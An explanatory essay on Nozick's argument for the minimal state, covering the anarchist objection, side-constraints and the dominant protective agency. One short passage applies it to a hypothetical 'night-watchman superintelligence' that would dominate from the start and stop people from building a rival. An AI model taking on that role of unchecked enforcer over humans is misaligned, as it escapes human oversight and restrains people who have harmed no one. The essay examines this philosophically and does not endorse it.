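# Nozick's Minimal State as a Model for a Superintelligent Protector

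## What did Nozick argue, and why does it bear on a superintelligent protector?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) argued that a state may protect people against violence, theft, fraud and breach of contract, but may do nothing more. He thought a state violates its citizens' rights if it forces some of them to help others or forbids them things for their own good. The book won the National Book Award for Philosophy and Religion in 1975. Most academic debate about it has concerned the second part, where Nozick attacks redistribution and the theory of justice of his Harvard colleague John Rawls. In the first part, he argues against people who think that even a state that only protects does too much. Eric Mack, a philosopher who has written about Nozick since the 1970s, estimates that this argument takes up about 40 percent of the book.

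### Rights without a state

Nozick starts from the state of nature described by the English philosopher John Locke in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where people have rights and may enforce them, but no state exists. Nobody may harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. Victims may fight back, take compensation from the offender and punish him, and others may help them. But people who judge their own cases overrate the injury and punish too harshly. The punished man then feels wronged, and a feud starts that neither side can reliably end, because a promise to stop gives the other side little assurance. Weak people may not be able to enforce their rights at all.

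Locke thought that government by consent was the remedy for the problems of life without government. Nozick thinks Locke reached this conclusion too quickly. In his view, we should first work out what people could arrange among themselves while acting within their rights, and only then ask which problems would remain for a state to solve. A very grim picture of life without government would make the case for the state easy, but no anarchist would accept it. Nozick therefore assumes that people mostly, though not always, act as they ought, which he considers the best anarchy one could reasonably hope for. If a state would arise even from those conditions without anyone doing wrong, the anarchist's objection in principle to the state fails.

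These rights are natural, meaning that people hold them whether or not any government or contract grants them. Nozick pictures them as a line around each person that marks off an area in moral space, and he calls an act that enters the area a boundary crossing. Consent makes such an act permissible, so two boxers who agree to a match may hit each other, but a stranger who hits either of them crosses a boundary without consent. Philosophers dispute whether every crossing without consent violates a right, and Nozick himself allows some if the person who crosses pays full compensation.

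These rights are also negative. A right against attack obliges everyone else not to attack, but it obliges nobody to come to the rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* concludes that having a right does not entail having a right to its protection, so people without a state must, for the most part, buy protection.

Nozick distinguishes two kinds of state that both monopolise force but differ in whom they protect. An *ultraminimal state* forbids private force except in immediate self-defence, but protects only those who pay. If a woman has bought no protection and her neighbour steals her horse, she may fight him off during the theft, but she may not go after him the next morning to punish him or make him compensate her, and the state will not do so for her. A *minimal state*, or night-watchman state, keeps the same monopoly but protects everyone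 in its territory against violence, theft, fraud and breach of contract. Nozick compares it to an ultraminimal state that hands out tax-funded vouchers, good only for buying protection. The woman is far better off under the minimal state, but she is still not free to pursue the thief herself.

### The anarchist's dilemma

Individualist anarchists hold that any state violates natural rights, and would leave protection to competing providers. In the United States of the 1960s, this position developed in opposition to the novelist Ayn Rand, who taught that nobody may initiate force and wanted a government that used force only in retaliation. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, traces Nozick's argument to this dispute rather than to the academic political philosophy of his day.

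Roy Childs, then twenty years old, raised this difficulty in *Objectivism and the State* (1969), an open letter to Rand, who called her philosophy Objectivism. He argued that a government must either initiate force or cease to be a government. Suppose a citizen finds the government's service expensive and slow, and joins a protection agency that a friend has set up. The agency recovers stolen goods and enforces contracts, as the government does, and uses force only against aggressors. If the government closes the agency, or threatens to, it initiates force against someone who has initiated none, which Rand forbids. If it leaves the agency alone, it loses the monopoly that makes it a government and becomes one firm in a market for protection.

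Rand had already argued that retaliation needs objective rules of evidence and punishment, which cannot be left to individuals' discretion. She had also imagined the police of one agency arriving at a man's door to find the police of another agency guarding it. Childs replied that making steel needs objective rules too, yet nobody concludes that the state should own the steelworks. He added that if individuals cannot judge, officials cannot either, because they are also individuals. He argued that businessmen who stood to lose by a street battle between agencies would agree beforehand on how to settle disputes, much as a Canadian and an American already live side by side with no common government. Rand cancelled his subscription to her newsletter and, according to Warren, made no further comment. Warren adds that Childs himself later returned to supporting the minimal state.

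The dilemma is hard to escape if one accepts the case as Childs describes it, but it depends heavily on his stipulation that the rival agency uses force *only against aggressors*. Someone who finds its officers at the door has no way of knowing that. Nozick also stresses a difference that undermines the comparison with steel. Competing steelmakers only lose customers to each other, while competing protectors can end up fighting because of what they sell. Nozick's reply to the anarchists starts from these problems and addresses what people may do about an enforcer who might be in the right but whose methods they have no reason to trust.

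Nozick came to the problem through Murray Rothbard, the economist who led the free-market anarchists. Nozick writes in his acknowledgments that a long conversation with Rothbard, about six years before the book, stirred his interest in individualist anarchism. Earlier, arguments with Bruce Goldberg, a fellow graduate student at Princeton, had made him take libertarian views "seriously enough to want to refute them". Nozick had also met Rothbard before that long conversation. Ralph Raico, a member of Rothbard's circle whose recollections the Mises Institute has published, places Nozick's first evening at Rothbard's Manhattan apartment in the early 1960s.

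Rothbard objected to the minimal state on two grounds: it is funded by taxation, which he considered theft, and it can keep its monopoly only by suppressing rivals who do legitimate work. Mack thinks the tax objection doesn't apply to Nozick's state, which sells its services as a business does. The monopoly objection does apply, and Nozick presents it at full strength on the anarchists' behalf. The state punishes people who violate rights, so it cannot consistently treat such punishment as wrong in itself. It must therefore show what right a private person violates by punishing them too. If he violates none, the state violates his rights by punishing him for it.

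### Nozick's answer in outline

People in a state of nature would first band together for defence, then pay specialists to defend them. These private agencies would fight or come to terms until one agency, or one federation of agencies, had nearly all the clients and the most power in a territory. Nozick calls this the *dominant protective agency*. A few *independents* would remain outside it and insist on judging and enforcing their own rights. Nozick argues that the agency may stop them from punishing its clients by methods it does not know to be reliable and fair. He relies in part on a *procedural right* to be punished only by a method known to be reliable and fair. Anyone may resist an unreliable procedure, so the agency claims no special right, but only the agency is strong enough to do so against everyone else. This gives it a *de facto monopoly*. The ban leaves the independents exposed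 to the agency's clients. Under the *principle of compensation*, people who forbid a merely risky act for their own safety must make up the disadvantage to those they forbid, and the cheapest way to do that here is to protect the independents. An agency that holds the monopoly and also protects the independents is essentially a minimal state, and it can arise without anyone intending to create one.

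Locke had people agree to form a government, but Nozick takes pains to avoid a contract. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* reports that commentators disagree about why. Ralf Bader thinks a contract would have explained too little, because Nozick wanted to show political power arising from acts that had no political aim. Jeffrey Paul thinks it would have bound later generations who never signed. Warren adds that a state would wrong no one if every adult in its territory gave informed consent, so it is easy to show that a legitimate state is possible. Nozick must therefore be making the stronger claim that a state would arise among people who respect each other's rights, including people who never agreed to it. Warren argues that the attempt to show this fails at every step. Mack is more sympathetic, though he too finds the agency's right to supervise its rivals troubling.

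### The protector's paradox

The clients and fees belong to Nozick's story, but the difficulty underneath would face any body whose whole job is to stop people from interfering with one another. One may call it the *protector's paradox*. Neither the name nor the numbered form comes from Nozick or Childs, though the premises are the ones they were fighting over:

1. A protector may use force only against people who violate someone's rights or are about to.
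2. To keep the peace in a whole territory, a protector must use force, or the threat of it, to stop other people from enforcing rights on their own judgment.
3. Some of those people would violate nobody's rights by enforcing them.

To enforce non-interference among others, the protector must therefore use force against people who violate no rights, which its own rule forbids.

Childs accepts the premises and gives up the protector. Rand would have denied that a private person may retaliate on his own judgment. Nozick concedes that an independent's enforcement might well have gone ahead without violating anyone's rights, but he relaxes the rule about force so that a protector may also stop enforcement that is merely too risky, provided that it compensates the people it stops. His argument therefore depends heavily on how much risk is too much and who decides. He rejects the cruder solution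 of letting the protector violate a few rights to prevent more violations elsewhere, because he treats rights as side-constraints, limits on what an agent may itself do whatever goal it pursues.

One question is whether the protector's rule is logically consistent, meaning whether someone can condemn all violations of rights and uphold a monopoly of force without contradicting himself. Nozick thinks a defender of the ultraminimal state can, as long as he does not count the monopoly itself as a violation. But Nozick adds that a consistent position need not be acceptable.

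Whether the protector acts permissibly, however, depends on whether it wrongs the people it restrains, not on whether they must obey it. Bader, in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state*, reads Nozick as holding that a state can be justified in claiming a monopoly on coercion even though it has no authority and its citizens have no duty to obey it. A protector might therefore be permitted to stop an independent even if he does no wrong merely by ignoring its orders.

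A protector could treat everyone correctly today and still hold unchecked power tomorrow. Mack points out that Nozick's minimal state has no constitution and no separation of powers. Competition restrains an ordinary firm, but the dominant protection agency decides whether a would-be competitor is reliable enough to enter the market, and Mack expects it to use that position to its own advantage. Nozick acknowledges that the agency "alone is in a position to act solely by its own lights."

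The same issues would arise if people gave a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation, only the task of enforcing boundaries, as some proposals from 2025 and 2026 suggest. Such a *night-watchman superintelligence* might be dominant from the start, whereas Nozick's agency has to win its dominance client by client. Like the agency, it would have to stop people who had not yet harmed anyone, such as those building a rival. Nozick was writing about firms that need paying customers, so extending his argument to a machine that may need none is an inference that goes beyond what he argued.

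## Must a protector who forbids rights violations try to minimise them?

The protector's paradox would disappear if a protector were allowed to violate a few rights whenever that prevented many more violations. A ban on private enforcement would wrong some people who would have punished the right offender in the right measure. But if the ban prevented enough feuds and mistaken punishments, the protector could defend it by saying that it reduced violations overall. Nozick explains why he rejects that defence in the third chapter of his book.

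Nozick starts from an objection to the ultraminimal state. Its defender holds that protecting rights is the state's only legitimate job, so it seems inconsistent for him to accept a state that leaves people unprotected if they don't pay. Nozick answers that this objection assumes that anyone who cares about rights must treat their protection as a goal. Someone can also care about rights by accepting limits on what he himself does to others.

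### Goals and side-constraints

Utilitarians think we should bring about the greatest total happiness. Critics often object that a utilitarian would punish an innocent man to save a neighbourhood from a vengeful crowd. A common diagnosis is that utilitarians count too few things as good, and should count respect for rights among them. Nozick thinks this would not solve the problem. If we aimed for the fewest rights violations, weighted by seriousness, instead of the most happiness, we would have what he calls a *utilitarianism of rights*, and we would still have to violate one person's rights whenever that reduced the weighted total.

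Side-constraints have a different structure from a utilitarianism of rights. Let C be a list of things that nobody may do to other people, and G some goal. A utilitarian of rights picks the available act that leads to the fewest violations of C, no matter who commits them. Someone who treats C as a side-constraint first discards every act by which he himself would violate C, then asks which of the remaining acts best serves G. Nozick adds that he isn't claiming that morality contains any goals people must pursue, even within the constraints.

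The goal G can itself be to reduce rights violations. A protector that accepts side-constraints may therefore patrol the streets and chase burglars to reduce crime, as long as it violates nobody's rights. But hardly anyone would give up everything else to reduce violations. Nozick points out that most of us would rather live in a good society where people sometimes violate our rights than alone on a desert island, where nobody could.

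Nozick's main example is a mob, enraged by a crime, that is killing and burning its way through part of a town. An official could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. Nozick gives no numbers, but suppose that the mob will otherwise kill five people and that only an execution will satisfy it. If each killing counts as one violation, framing the man leads to one violation and refusing leads to five, so a utilitarian of rights must frame him.

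Giving extra weight to injustice by officials makes this result less common but does not rule it out. Suppose a wrongful execution counts as much as *w* ordinary killings and calms the mob with probability *p*. Framing the man then gives an expected total of *w* + 5(1 − *p*), against 5 for refusing, so framing is better whenever *w* is less than 5*p*. With *w* = 1, the official should execute an innocent man for a one-in-four chance of calming the mob. With *w* = 3, he needs a chance above 60 percent. However high we set *w*, framing is still better if the mob would otherwise kill enough people.

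An official who accepts side-constraints rules out framing an innocent person before he does any of this arithmetic. He may still warn the residents, call for help or fight the rioters. If all of that fails and five people die, the mob has violated their rights and he has not. Fifty deaths instead of five would not change what he may do, although Nozick leaves open whether catastrophes are an exception.

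### Can a goal imitate a constraint?

In a footnote, Nozick considers a trick for turning the constraint back into a goal. Each person could give his own violations infinite negative weight and everyone else's only finite negative weight. Framing the man would then count as worse than the five killings, and the official would refuse to do it however many lives were at stake.

Nozick calls such devices "gimmicky", and thinks a careful definition should not allow them to turn a constraint view into an end-state view. He does not argue for this at length, but he names the two features they depend on, and both are suspicious. If one item has infinite weight, the official never really weighs it against anything, so the supposed goal is really a prohibition. The phrase "my violating rights" also gives every person a different goal. The official and the rioter each have the goal that he himself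 should not kill, so there is no longer one result that everybody should help to bring about.

Nozick also refers to a mathematical method for minimising a quantity under constraints. One replaces the constraints with a penalty for violating them, then solves a series of these easier problems with different penalties. But he notes that the penalty functions include the constraints. One must already know what is forbidden before writing the penalty.

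Some later philosophers take the translation more seriously. Hammerton, for example, argues that if there are constraints at all, they are themselves maximising rules, and that consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, may explain them best. But very large weights cause problems when people are unsure what morality forbids. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, imagines a constraint that we may not break even to save a million lives, so that breaking it must count as worse than a million deaths. Suppose someone can save ten thousand people by an act that she thinks has a 1 percent chance of violating this constraint. One percent of something worse than a million deaths is worse than ten thousand deaths, so she must let them die. Pruss finds this very implausible. An infinite weight would be worse still, because *any* chance of a violation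 would then outweigh any number of lives.

This matters for a protector, which can seldom be certain that it is arresting the right person. Calling the prohibition a side-constraint does not solve the problem either, because someone who rules out every act that violates rights must still say how likely a violation has to be before he rules out the act. Nozick does not discuss risk until his next chapter.

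The imitation can also give the wrong answer when a person will have violated someone's rights whichever option he chooses. Suppose a man has poisoned five people and can get the antidote only by killing a sixth. If his goal is to kill as few people as possible himself, he should kill the sixth, but a side-constraint forbids it. One could narrow the goal further, to not killing anyone *now*. Otsuka (2011), in *Are deontological constraints irrational?*, rejects both kinds of goal. According to Bader and Meadowcroft, in *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick’s Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he thinks the first faces straightforward counterexamples and the second relies on morally arbitrary distinctions.

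### What the consistency argument leaves open

Nozick can use side-constraints to argue that a supporter of the ultraminimal state is consistent. The supporter holds that forcing you to contribute to another's welfare violates your rights, but that failing to help you protect your rights does not.

In the earlier example, a woman has bought no protection and her neighbour steals her horse. The thief violates her rights, but the state doesn't violate them by failing to chase him. If it taxed her other neighbours to pay for a detective, it would violate their rights. Someone can therefore condemn every violation of rights and still accept a state that leaves her without help.

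The woman can also complain that the state stops her when she sets out the next morning to find the thief. Its defender cannot reply that the state merely failed to help her, because here it acts against her. If she had a right to pursue the thief, the state violates that right and its defender contradicts himself. This is why Nozick calls the position consistent only if the monopoly does not itself violate rights. The consistency argument answers people who think the state protects too few people, but it does not answer the individualist anarchist, who says that the monopoly does violate rights.

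Side-constraints make that objection harder to answer, though Nozick doesn't put it this way. A utilitarian of rights could admit that the state wrongs the woman and point to the feuds that the ban prevents. Nozick cannot say this, for the same reason that the official cannot justify framing an innocent man by pointing to the five people he would save. Nozick has to show that stopping her is a permissible way to treat *her*, and for that he relies on his claims about risk, procedure and compensation.

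### Force against aggressors and against innocent people

None of this prevents a protector from doing ordinary police work. According to Vallentyne (2006), in *Robert Nozick, Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick's theory gives each person an immunity against losing his rights, including the right to enforce them, as long as he has not violated and is not violating others' rights.

A burglar has given up this immunity, so the constraint doesn't forbid a protector from dragging him out of the house. A protector who does this is not sacrificing his rights in order to reduce the total number of violations. Stopping clients who take private revenge is also easy to justify, since they agreed by contract to leave enforcement to the agency. But the woman who pursues the real thief has neither attacked an innocent person nor signed anything. Her immunity is intact, so the officers need a different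 justification for restraining her, even if they hold her exactly as they hold the burglar.

Even defensive force raises problems that Nozick doesn't solve. He imagines that you are at the bottom of a deep well and someone throws a man down at you. The man will crush you to death but survive the fall. You have a ray gun that could disintegrate him. Nozick calls him an *innocent threat* because he is part of a process that will kill you but didn't choose to be. If he had chosen it, he would be an aggressor. Libertarians usually forbid violence against innocent people, which seems to mean that you must let yourself be crushed. Nozick thinks different principles must apply to innocent threats, but he doesn't say what they are.

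An *innocent shield* threatens nobody but stands in the way of the only effective defence. Nozick's example is an aggressor who straps innocent people to the front of his tanks, so that nobody can hit the tanks without hitting them. He distinguishes this from torturing an aggressor's child to make the parent surrender, because the child isn't shielding anyone. May you fire at the tanks? If so, may the people strapped to them shoot back in self-defence? And if you attack an innocent threat, do you become an innocent threat to him, so that he may use force against you? Nozick says he will "tiptoe around" these questions, but admits that any view that makes non-aggression central must answer them at some point.

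Innocent threats are even harder for a protector. If you were at the bottom of the well, you might claim that you may prefer your own life to a stranger's. A guard standing at the top with the ray gun is not in danger himself, and must choose between two people who have attacked nobody. It is not obvious that he may shoot the falling man just because the man at the bottom has paid for protection.

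Mistaken avengers do not quite fit the category of innocent threats either. A man who honestly but wrongly believes that his neighbour stole his horse, and comes to punish him, is a danger to an innocent person. He differs from the falling man because he chose to come, and from the burglar because he thinks he is enforcing a right. Nozick does not settle in his third chapter how much force a protector may use against him.

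### Is it irrational to refuse one violation that would prevent many?

If violating rights is so bad, why should anyone refuse to commit one violation that would prevent several others? Philosophers call this the *paradox of deontology*. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes an agent who can stop two others from violating the rights of two people, but only by violating a third person's rights in the same way. All three victims have the same right, and the violations are equally serious, yet most of us still think she must not do it.

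Nozick raises the objection himself and begins his answer with Immanuel Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. Nozick observes that if Kant had been a utilitarian of rights, he would have told us to minimise the use of people as means, which may require using someone as a means. Kant instead told each of us not to use people this way at all.

Nozick argues that we should prefer Kant's rule because people are separate. I may go to the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. This reasoning does not justify harming one member of society for the sake of a larger gain to others, because no social entity suffers the harm and then enjoys the gain. The man whom the official frames has only one life, and nothing that happens to the five makes up for his losing it.

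According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument has two gaps. First, a utilitarian need not believe in a social entity. She can hold that it is rational to reduce suffering no matter who suffers, and that the visit to the dentist is a case where only one person is involved. Second, even if no gain to the five can compensate the one, it does not follow that whoever sacrifices him *wrongs* him. Nozick asserts both that the one cannot be compensated and that he is wronged, without noticing that the second claim needs its own argument.

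Another problem is that the five are separate people too. Dufner (2011), in *Does the “Separateness of Persons” support Moderate Moral Side Constraints?*, points out that each of them has a life of his own, and that their killers will use them as mere means just as the official would use the innocent man. She compares Nozick with the philosopher John Taurek, who appealed to similar considerations to argue that we should not add up different people's losses. Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save one drowning person or several.

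Dufner thinks this leaves libertarians with a dilemma. If the separateness of persons forbids adding up losses, it explains why we must not kill one person to save five, but it also commits libertarians to Taurek's coin toss between saving one person and saving five. A protector with one patrol car would have no reason to send it to a house where five people are in danger rather than to a house where one is. Most deontologists would send it to the five. Libertarians could allow this and still forbid the killing by saying that each agent is especially responsible for his own acts. But Dufner sees nothing in the separateness of persons that makes the separateness of agents matter more than the separateness of victims.

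Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, praises Nozick's account of what a side-constraint is, but accuses him of an "illicit slide" from "to some extent" to "entirely". Most of us accept that there are some things we may not do to a person for the general good. It doesn't follow that constraints are all there is to the morality of force, or that they are absolute. Bader and Meadowcroft report that Arneson thinks Nozick's arguments support at most a moderate theory, which includes both goals and constraints and principles for weighing them against each other. On such a theory, one might refuse to frame a man to save five lives but still prick his finger without his consent to save many (the second example is Vallentyne's).

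Nozick gives a partial answer in his remarks about tools. If someone lends you a tool on condition that you don't use it in a certain way unless the gain is large enough, it is still a tool, even for that use. It stops being a tool for that use only if you may never override the condition. By this reasoning, a person whose rights can be overridden for a large enough gain is still available for other people's purposes. But Nozick weakens this answer because he leaves open an exception for catastrophes.

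*Arneson vs. Nozick on Libertarian Rights*, a reply to Arneson on the Nozick-sympathetic blog *Natural Rights Libertarian*, concedes that constraints have exceptions, since no sane person would let everyone else on Earth die to avoid torturing one innocent person to death. But it argues that this concession does almost no damage to libertarianism, because a very strong presumption in favour of rights would still rule out nearly all redistribution. That may well be right about redistribution, but the concession is more of a problem in the dispute with the anarchist. If preventing enough harm can outweigh a constraint, the defender of a monopoly can again point to the violence it prevents. The argument then depends on how much violence competing enforcers would cause, which Nozick wanted to avoid.

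Several later philosophers have tried to give side-constraints the foundation Nozick left unfinished. In *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005), Mack starts from the idea that a person may decline to sacrifice herself for the best overall result, and argues that other people must therefore not suppress her use of this prerogative, even when that would serve the overall good. Steuwer's *Constraints, you, and your victims* (2023) instead bases constraints on the relation between an agent and the particular people he would harm.

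Bruns (2021) thinks in *The Paradox of Deontology* that earlier answers failed because they treated two puzzles as one. In his example, you could murder your rich uncle and give his money to charity, and if you don't, James will murder two uncles of his own for the same purpose. The first puzzle is how it can be *rational* to condemn murder and yet refuse to reduce the number of murders. One could answer that you morally ought to avoid committing murder yourself, whatever James does. But this raises the second puzzle, which is that caring so much about your own record seems morally inappropriate when two lives are at stake.

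Bruns's solution concerns the victims instead. Building on the philosopher Frances Kamm's work, he argues that constraints express a moral status that everyone has, which he calls inviolability. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent two murders, nobody would have this status, including the two people saved. If it is impermissible, everyone has it, even the two whom James murders, because his violating their rights doesn't make it permissible to treat them that way. More murders may happen in a world with constraints, but Bruns thinks our standing as persons takes priority over what happens to us. He claims only that this makes belief in constraints coherent, not that it would convert a committed utilitarian.

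The more inviolable people are, however, the fewer things anyone may do to save them, and Otsuka thinks this loss of what he calls "saveability" counts against the status defence. The five might reasonably ask why a status that guarantees their deaths should matter more to them than being rescued. Bruns's reply partly answers the charge of irrationality, since more killing could not promote the value he appeals to, but it is less clear that this value justifies the lives lost by respecting it.

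The appeal to inviolability also fits the framed man better than it fits an independent. Nozick doesn't make this comparison. The official needs the innocent man, because he cannot calm the mob without punishing somebody. A protector who stops an independent doesn't need him and would be better off if he were absent. A rule against using people does not obviously forbid stopping someone who is merely in the way. Nozick's broader principle that no one may be sacrificed for others seems to cover the independent, since he loses some of his liberty so that the protector's clients can be safer. But whether this loss amounts to a *sacrifice* depends on how much his methods endanger them and on what he receives in return.

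## How could one protective agency come to dominate without wronging anyone?

An agency can restrain independents only if it is stronger than they are. If it became strong by conquest, an anarchist could object to that alone, whatever the agency did next. Nozick therefore tries to show, in his second chapter, that people buying protection could produce a dominant agency without violating anyone's rights.

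### From self-help to a dominant agency

Nozick first imagines neighbours in the state of nature who form a mutual-protection group, in which everyone answers any member's call. But then everyone is always on call, and a paranoid member can summon the whole group just by saying that someone has wronged him. Quarrels between members are worse, because each calls on the others for help. If the group stayed out of them, it might split into factions, and aggressors would join as many groups as possible to escape retaliation. So Nozick expects the surviving groups to adopt some procedure for finding out who is in the right. He also expects entrepreneurs to hire guards and sell protection, with more elaborate policies at higher prices.

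People could still take their disputes to a separate judge, as some now take them to religious courts. But someone must make the loser comply, which Nozick thinks is why people end up using the state's courts. For similar reasons, he expects one firm to end up both judging disputes and enforcing the rulings. The firm can also discourage private revenge without banning it, by refusing to protect a client against the counterattack his revenge provokes.

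Suppose Ann's agency concludes that Bob robbed her, but Bob's agency concludes that he is innocent. Nozick considers three outcomes:

1. The agencies fight and one of them always wins, so the loser's clients switch to the winner.
2. Each agency wins near its own headquarters, and people who live under one agency's power but buy from the other either move or switch.
3. The agencies are evenly matched, or foresee that fighting will be costly, and agree to let a third judge decide the cases on which they differ.

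If the agencies agree on a judge, Nozick counts them as parts of "one unified federal judicial system", even though they remain separate firms. In all three cases, almost everyone in an area ends up under a common system that judges their competing claims.

Nozick thinks this market tends towards monopoly because the value of protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. Most goods are different, since a grocer who loses some customers can still sell the rest the same bread. Nozick gives no figures, but suppose that agency A beats agency B in every fight and that everyone is equally likely to quarrel with everyone else. B then fails its clients in a share of their disputes equal to A's share of the population. If some of B's clients move to A and raise its share from 50 to 70 percent, B's failure rate rises from 50 to 70 percent too, which gives its remaining clients an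 even stronger reason to leave.

### Why Nozick wants an invisible hand

An *invisible-hand explanation* shows how something that looks designed arose without anyone intending it. Nozick's example is money. In a barter economy, people accept goods they don't need if they expect others to accept them later. This makes those goods even easier to trade, until everyone uses a few durable, divisible and portable goods as money, without anyone having to propose it or sign an agreement.

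Nozick distinguishes two ways this can work. A filter removes whatever doesn't fit the pattern, as natural selection does. In an equilibrium process, the pattern results from people repeatedly adjusting to their neighbours. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that people who want only a slight majority of neighbours from their own group, say 55 percent, can produce extreme segregation by moving house.

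Nozick prefers such explanations because they don't assume what they are supposed to explain. If we say that people created a state because they wanted one, we have already used the idea of a state. We can instead start from people who want to keep their horses safe, and explain politics in terms of something that isn't political. He thinks we would learn a lot from this explanation even if no state ever arose that way.

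But an unintended result may also be unwelcome, as Schelling's example shows. According to Bader's *Counterfactual justifications of the state*, the political theorist David Miller makes this point about Nozick's agencies. Each person may have good reason to join the largest agency, but it doesn't follow that people collectively have reason to welcome its dominance. Nozick himself says that showing how a state would arise through inevitable decay would not justify it.

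### Would protection become a monopoly?

Rothbard thought many agencies would survive side by side. In Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, he argues, as Childs had in his letter to Rand, that agencies would agree in advance on how to settle disputes and which arbitrators to use, and would sell these agreements as part of their service. He accepts that two agencies might choose a third judge, but he denies that this creates a single system. Each dispute has two parties and needs only one arbitrator, and different pairs of agencies could choose different ones. The United States already had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators when he wrote.

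Rothbard also says that if agencies fight, at least one of them must be committing aggression, although Nozick assumed that they all act in good faith. Nozick can answer that honest agencies may disagree about whether Bob is a thief, but one of them is still wrong. If that agency wins, it may punish an innocent man or leave a real victim without redress. An agency that wins dominance in battle has therefore probably violated some rights, even if unintentionally. Nozick needs a history without such violations, and he gets it only if the agencies agree on a judge before they fight. That is also the case in which it is least obvious that any agency dominates.

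Rothbard's historical examples are harder to assess. He points to the medieval fairs of Champagne, where courts run by merchants, nobles and the Church competed for business, and to Ireland, where he says competing jurists and protection agencies coexisted for a thousand years until Cromwell's conquest. These cases count against Nozick's claim that competing protectors can't coexist. But some of the Champagne courts belonged to people who already had political power, and the Irish system ended when a stronger force arrived from outside, which is the kind of weakness Nozick had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* records Rothbard's further argument that if protection were a natural monopoly, at least some states should have arisen through voluntary subscription, and none did. Nozick could reply that conquerors usually set up states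 before voluntary ones could form.

In *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, Childs (1977) objects to calling cooperating agencies a monopoly. Warren repeats his remark that one might as well say all the world's farmers together have a monopoly on food. Davidson (1977), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, compares the agencies to telephone companies that connect their lines so that their customers can call each other. They still compete on price, and none can charge what a monopolist would.

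This is right about prices, but a state's monopoly is over the final say on the use of force, and firms that compete on price can still share a final authority. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this point against David Friedman, another free-market anarchist, in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*. He argues that protection is a network industry, in which firms can win customers only if they cooperate with their competitors. An agency's clients mind if other agencies ignore its rulings, whereas shoppers don't mind if their supermarket is in a price war. In the example with agencies A and B, a newcomer that A's network refuses to recognise would be just as useless to its clients in 70 percent of their disputes, even if nobody fought.

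Cowen adds that if agencies can work together to punish outlaws, they can also work together to keep out honest rivals, divide up territory and impose taxes. Anarchists need the first kind of cooperation without the second. In his view, having many firms is no safeguard, because safety depends on how many independent sources of final judgment there are.

Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, reply that Cowen confuses self-enforcing cooperation with cooperation that isn't. An agreement to arbitrate is self-enforcing if breaking it leads to a damaging fight. A price cartel is less stable, because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others. Cowen answers that the network can also refuse to deal with members who cheat, though this works only if the other members stick to the boycott. Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*,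 takes a middle position. He sees room for optimism that network effects are weak, but finds collusion worrying enough to propose antitrust rules for private law. Enforcing those rules against every agency would require a body that looks a lot like a state.

Cowen makes dominance plausible, but he isn't defending Nozick. His network may use aggressive force to keep its position, which Nozick's agencies are not allowed to do. They may refuse to recognise a newcomer's rulings, since nobody has a right to another firm's cooperation. So Nozick needs such refusals to be enough to keep the network dominant, at least until the newcomer tries to punish one of the network's clients.

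### Is the explanation incoherent?

Davidson's main objection is that Nozick confuses what people would do with what they ought to do. An invisible-hand explanation should describe how people actually respond to their circumstances. But Nozick says the dominant agency would protect people who are not its clients because it is morally required to. Davidson sees no reason to expect a profit-seeking monopolist to meet that requirement. Childs adds that outlawing competitors is a conscious decision, not the result of an invisible hand.

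Bader gives the best reply, reading Nozick as asking what would happen if the protector compensated for every violation of rights. Incentives explain why an agency becomes dominant and restrains independents, but the question already assumes that the agency then gives them the compensation it owes. Its staff may make every decision consciously, as long as they aim to protect or compensate particular people rather than to found a state. This reading makes the argument coherent, but it also means that Nozick hasn't predicted that a real agency would protect outsiders.

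Davidson also asks why this process would produce borders, since an agency entitled to stop a risky enforcer a mile away would seem equally entitled to stop one a thousand miles away. People near the edge of its territory could still switch agencies, and a rival could buy a strip of land inside that territory and open a branch there. Davidson concludes that Nozick's state would have to be universal. Nozick answers that an agency's power declines with distance from its headquarters, so rough borders would form where two agencies are about equally strong. This answer is reasonable if enforcers travel on horseback, but it makes the borders depend on how far force can reach.

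The agency is also still a business. Davidson asks what would stop its owners from merging it with a cookie company, or its enemies from buying a controlling share. Nozick describes how an agency could gain power innocently, but says little in this part of the book about who may own the agency afterwards.

### What can a hypothetical history justify?

Even if Nozick's story is coherent, it is unclear why it should matter for a state that arose by conquest. Nozick's own theory of property seems to rule out justifying a state by how it could have arisen, because he says that a thief isn't entitled to his loot merely because his victims could have given it to him.

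Warren separates two claims Nozick might be making. The weaker claim is that a minimal state *could* arise without violating rights, even if some people never consented. This would refute the view that a state needs everyone's consent, but it would not justify any existing state. The stronger claim is that a minimal state *would* have arisen if nobody had done anything impermissible. To justify an existing state, Nozick also needs the principle that a state is justified now if it would have arisen that way.

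Warren thinks that protection agencies could grow and that one could come to dominate, but that neither has to happen. Firms might instead specialise in different services, which other firms would then bundle together, or several agencies might settle into a stalemate or a stable market. Cowen gives some reason to expect agencies to consolidate, but doesn't come close to proving that they would do so without wronging anyone.

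Bader defends the missing principle by comparing it to how we remedy theft. A thief should return your car because you would still have it if he hadn't stolen it. Similarly, since real states have violated rights, we should ask what institutions would exist in the closest possible world where they had not. This would explain why Nozick uses an invisible-hand explanation. A world where people respond to ordinary incentives is fairly close to ours, much closer than one where everyone signs a social contract, and many different starting points might lead to the same result.

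Rothbard joked that Nozick should call for abolishing all existing states and then wait for an invisible-hand process to produce a new one. On Bader's reading, Nozick doesn't have to, because a state with a violent past can become more justified by shrinking towards the minimal state that would have arisen without the violence.

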